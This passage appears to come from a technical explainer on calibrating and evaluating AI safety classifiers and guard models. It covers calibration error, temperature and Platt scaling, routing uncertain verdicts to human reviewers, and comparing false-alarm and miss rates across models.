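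Judges used new facts better than new standards. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, which would not have been in most of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, though the benefit varied and one judge did slightly worse. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. An operator can therefore add a glossary of new slang to the instructions without retraining the model.

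### What a confidence score means

A check that gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence should be right on about 90 of them. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error. A program groups verdicts by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size:

calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

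For example, suppose a model gives 600 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.98 and gets 90% of them right, and gives another 400 with an average confidence of 0.80 and gets 65% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.108.

*Safety-Flag* measures a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to its two possible answers. All six general-purpose models in its main comparison were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.126 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.368 for Llama. OLMo had almost the lowest error, 0.127, but missed more than half of the harmful texts, so a low calibration error does not make a model a good check.

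Some services hide these probabilities. An operator can instead ask the judge to state its confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities for all six models, but slightly worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that the guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can be overconfident too. Training them to treat paraphrases of a text alike improved their calibration about as much as correcting it directly did.

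Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report a calibration error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard judges a reply by hiding parts of it and testing whether it can restore them better if it assumes the reply is safe or unsafe, rather than by predicting a label. Its verdict therefore depends on the whole reply. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" largely decided the verdicts of ordinary guards, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse them.

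### Temperature scaling

The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. As in the earlier classifier, let *z* be the total that the sigmoid turns into a score *p*, so *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Temperature scaling divides every total by the same number *T*:

corrected score = σ(*z* / *T*)

An engineer finds *T* by trying values on labelled texts and keeping the one that makes the scores fit the labels best. For Gemma 2 9B, the best *T* was about 6.2. If Gemma flags a text with a score of 0.99, *z* is 4.60. Dividing *z* by 6.2 gives 0.74, which corresponds to a corrected score of 0.68. On texts not used to choose *T*, the correction cut Gemma's calibration error from 0.169 to 0.037.

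Dividing all the totals by the same positive number doesn't change their signs or their order. A score above 0.5 therefore stays above 0.5, and both the verdicts and the ranking stay the same. The operator gets better calibrated scores but exactly the same false alarms and misses.

This holds only if the threshold is 0.5 or the operator converts the threshold along with the scores. For Gemma, a threshold of 0.9 on the original scores becomes 0.59 on the corrected ones. An operator who kept 0.9 would fail only texts with an original score above 0.999998.

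Temperature scaling also can't correct for a different base rate, which made Perspective's scores easy to misread. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes Platt scaling, which rescales the total and adds a constant to it. If half of the test texts are harmful but only 0.1% of live replies are, the constant should be about ln(0.001 / 0.999) = −6.9, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.009. This assumes the harmful and harmless live replies are otherwise like those in the test.

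### Sending uncertain cases to people

An operator can let the model decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. *Safety-Flag* measures how many errors remain among the automated verdicts:

| Model | Error rate, all texts | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |

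If reviewers check the half of the texts on which Gemma is less certain, its error rate on the other half is 8.4%, compared with 17.3% across all the texts. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the overall error rate would fall to 4.2%. The method helps OLMo much less, because it makes many of its errors with high confidence. Temperature scaling can't improve these results, because it doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence.

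A chatbot that sends a million replies a day could not have people review half of them. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than 500 people working eight-hour days, and users would have to wait for them. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer difficult cases than this test, so an operator could review a much smaller share. Replies with uncertain verdicts can also go to a stronger model, as in a cascade.

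Repeating the check is a poor substitute for using the model's own probabilities. *Safety-Flag* also ranked verdicts by how well five answers from the same model agreed, and for all six models this separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. A model can make the same mistake all five times, and this method then treats the wrong verdict as certain.

### The cost of each kind of error

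The better model also depends on how common harmful texts are and how much each kind of error matters. *Safety-Flag* combines these in one formula:

cost = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

Here π is the base rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. The table below compares OLMo and Qwen2.5 32B at λ = 1. Its last column is for passing every reply, which gives no false alarms and a miss rate of 100%.

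| Share of texts that are harmful | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.120 | 0.181 | 0.050 |
| 20% | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.320 | 0.137 | 0.500 |

OLMo makes fewer errors than Qwen when harmful texts are rare, because it raises fewer false alarms. When more than about 16% of texts are harmful, Qwen makes fewer errors, because OLMo misses more of them. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen is the better choice above about 2%.

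*Safety-Flag* recommends OLMo when harmful content is rare, but it does not compare the models with using no check. With these error rates, OLMo is never the best of the three options, because wherever it beats Qwen, passing every reply is better than using OLMo.

At a base rate of 0.1%, Qwen would be worth running only if one miss were at least 200 times as bad as one false alarm. That is plausible for instructions to build a weapon but not for mild rudeness. However, the false-alarm rates come from difficult texts. A check with fewer false alarms on ordinary replies would be worth running even if a miss were much less than 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

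### Older guards and BELLS-O

*Safety-Flag* also tested four guard models, leaving out the collection on everyday morality:

| Guard | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

These miss rates are higher than those of the best guards on BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, which missed only about 5% of harmful replies. The difference may be because those two guards are newer. A smaller version of ShieldGemma did badly on BELLS-O too.

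The texts also differ. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, while *Safety-Flag* includes insults that depend on the conversation and hateful statements without slurs. The hateful statements come from ToxiGen, on which Perspective also did badly.

Miss rates also depend on which harms a classifier's policy covers. ShieldGemma's policy includes only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful texts in BeaverTails, a collection that covers fourteen. WildGuard and Aegis had lower miss rates, but each had an advantage on one of the collections because its training data overlapped with that collection.
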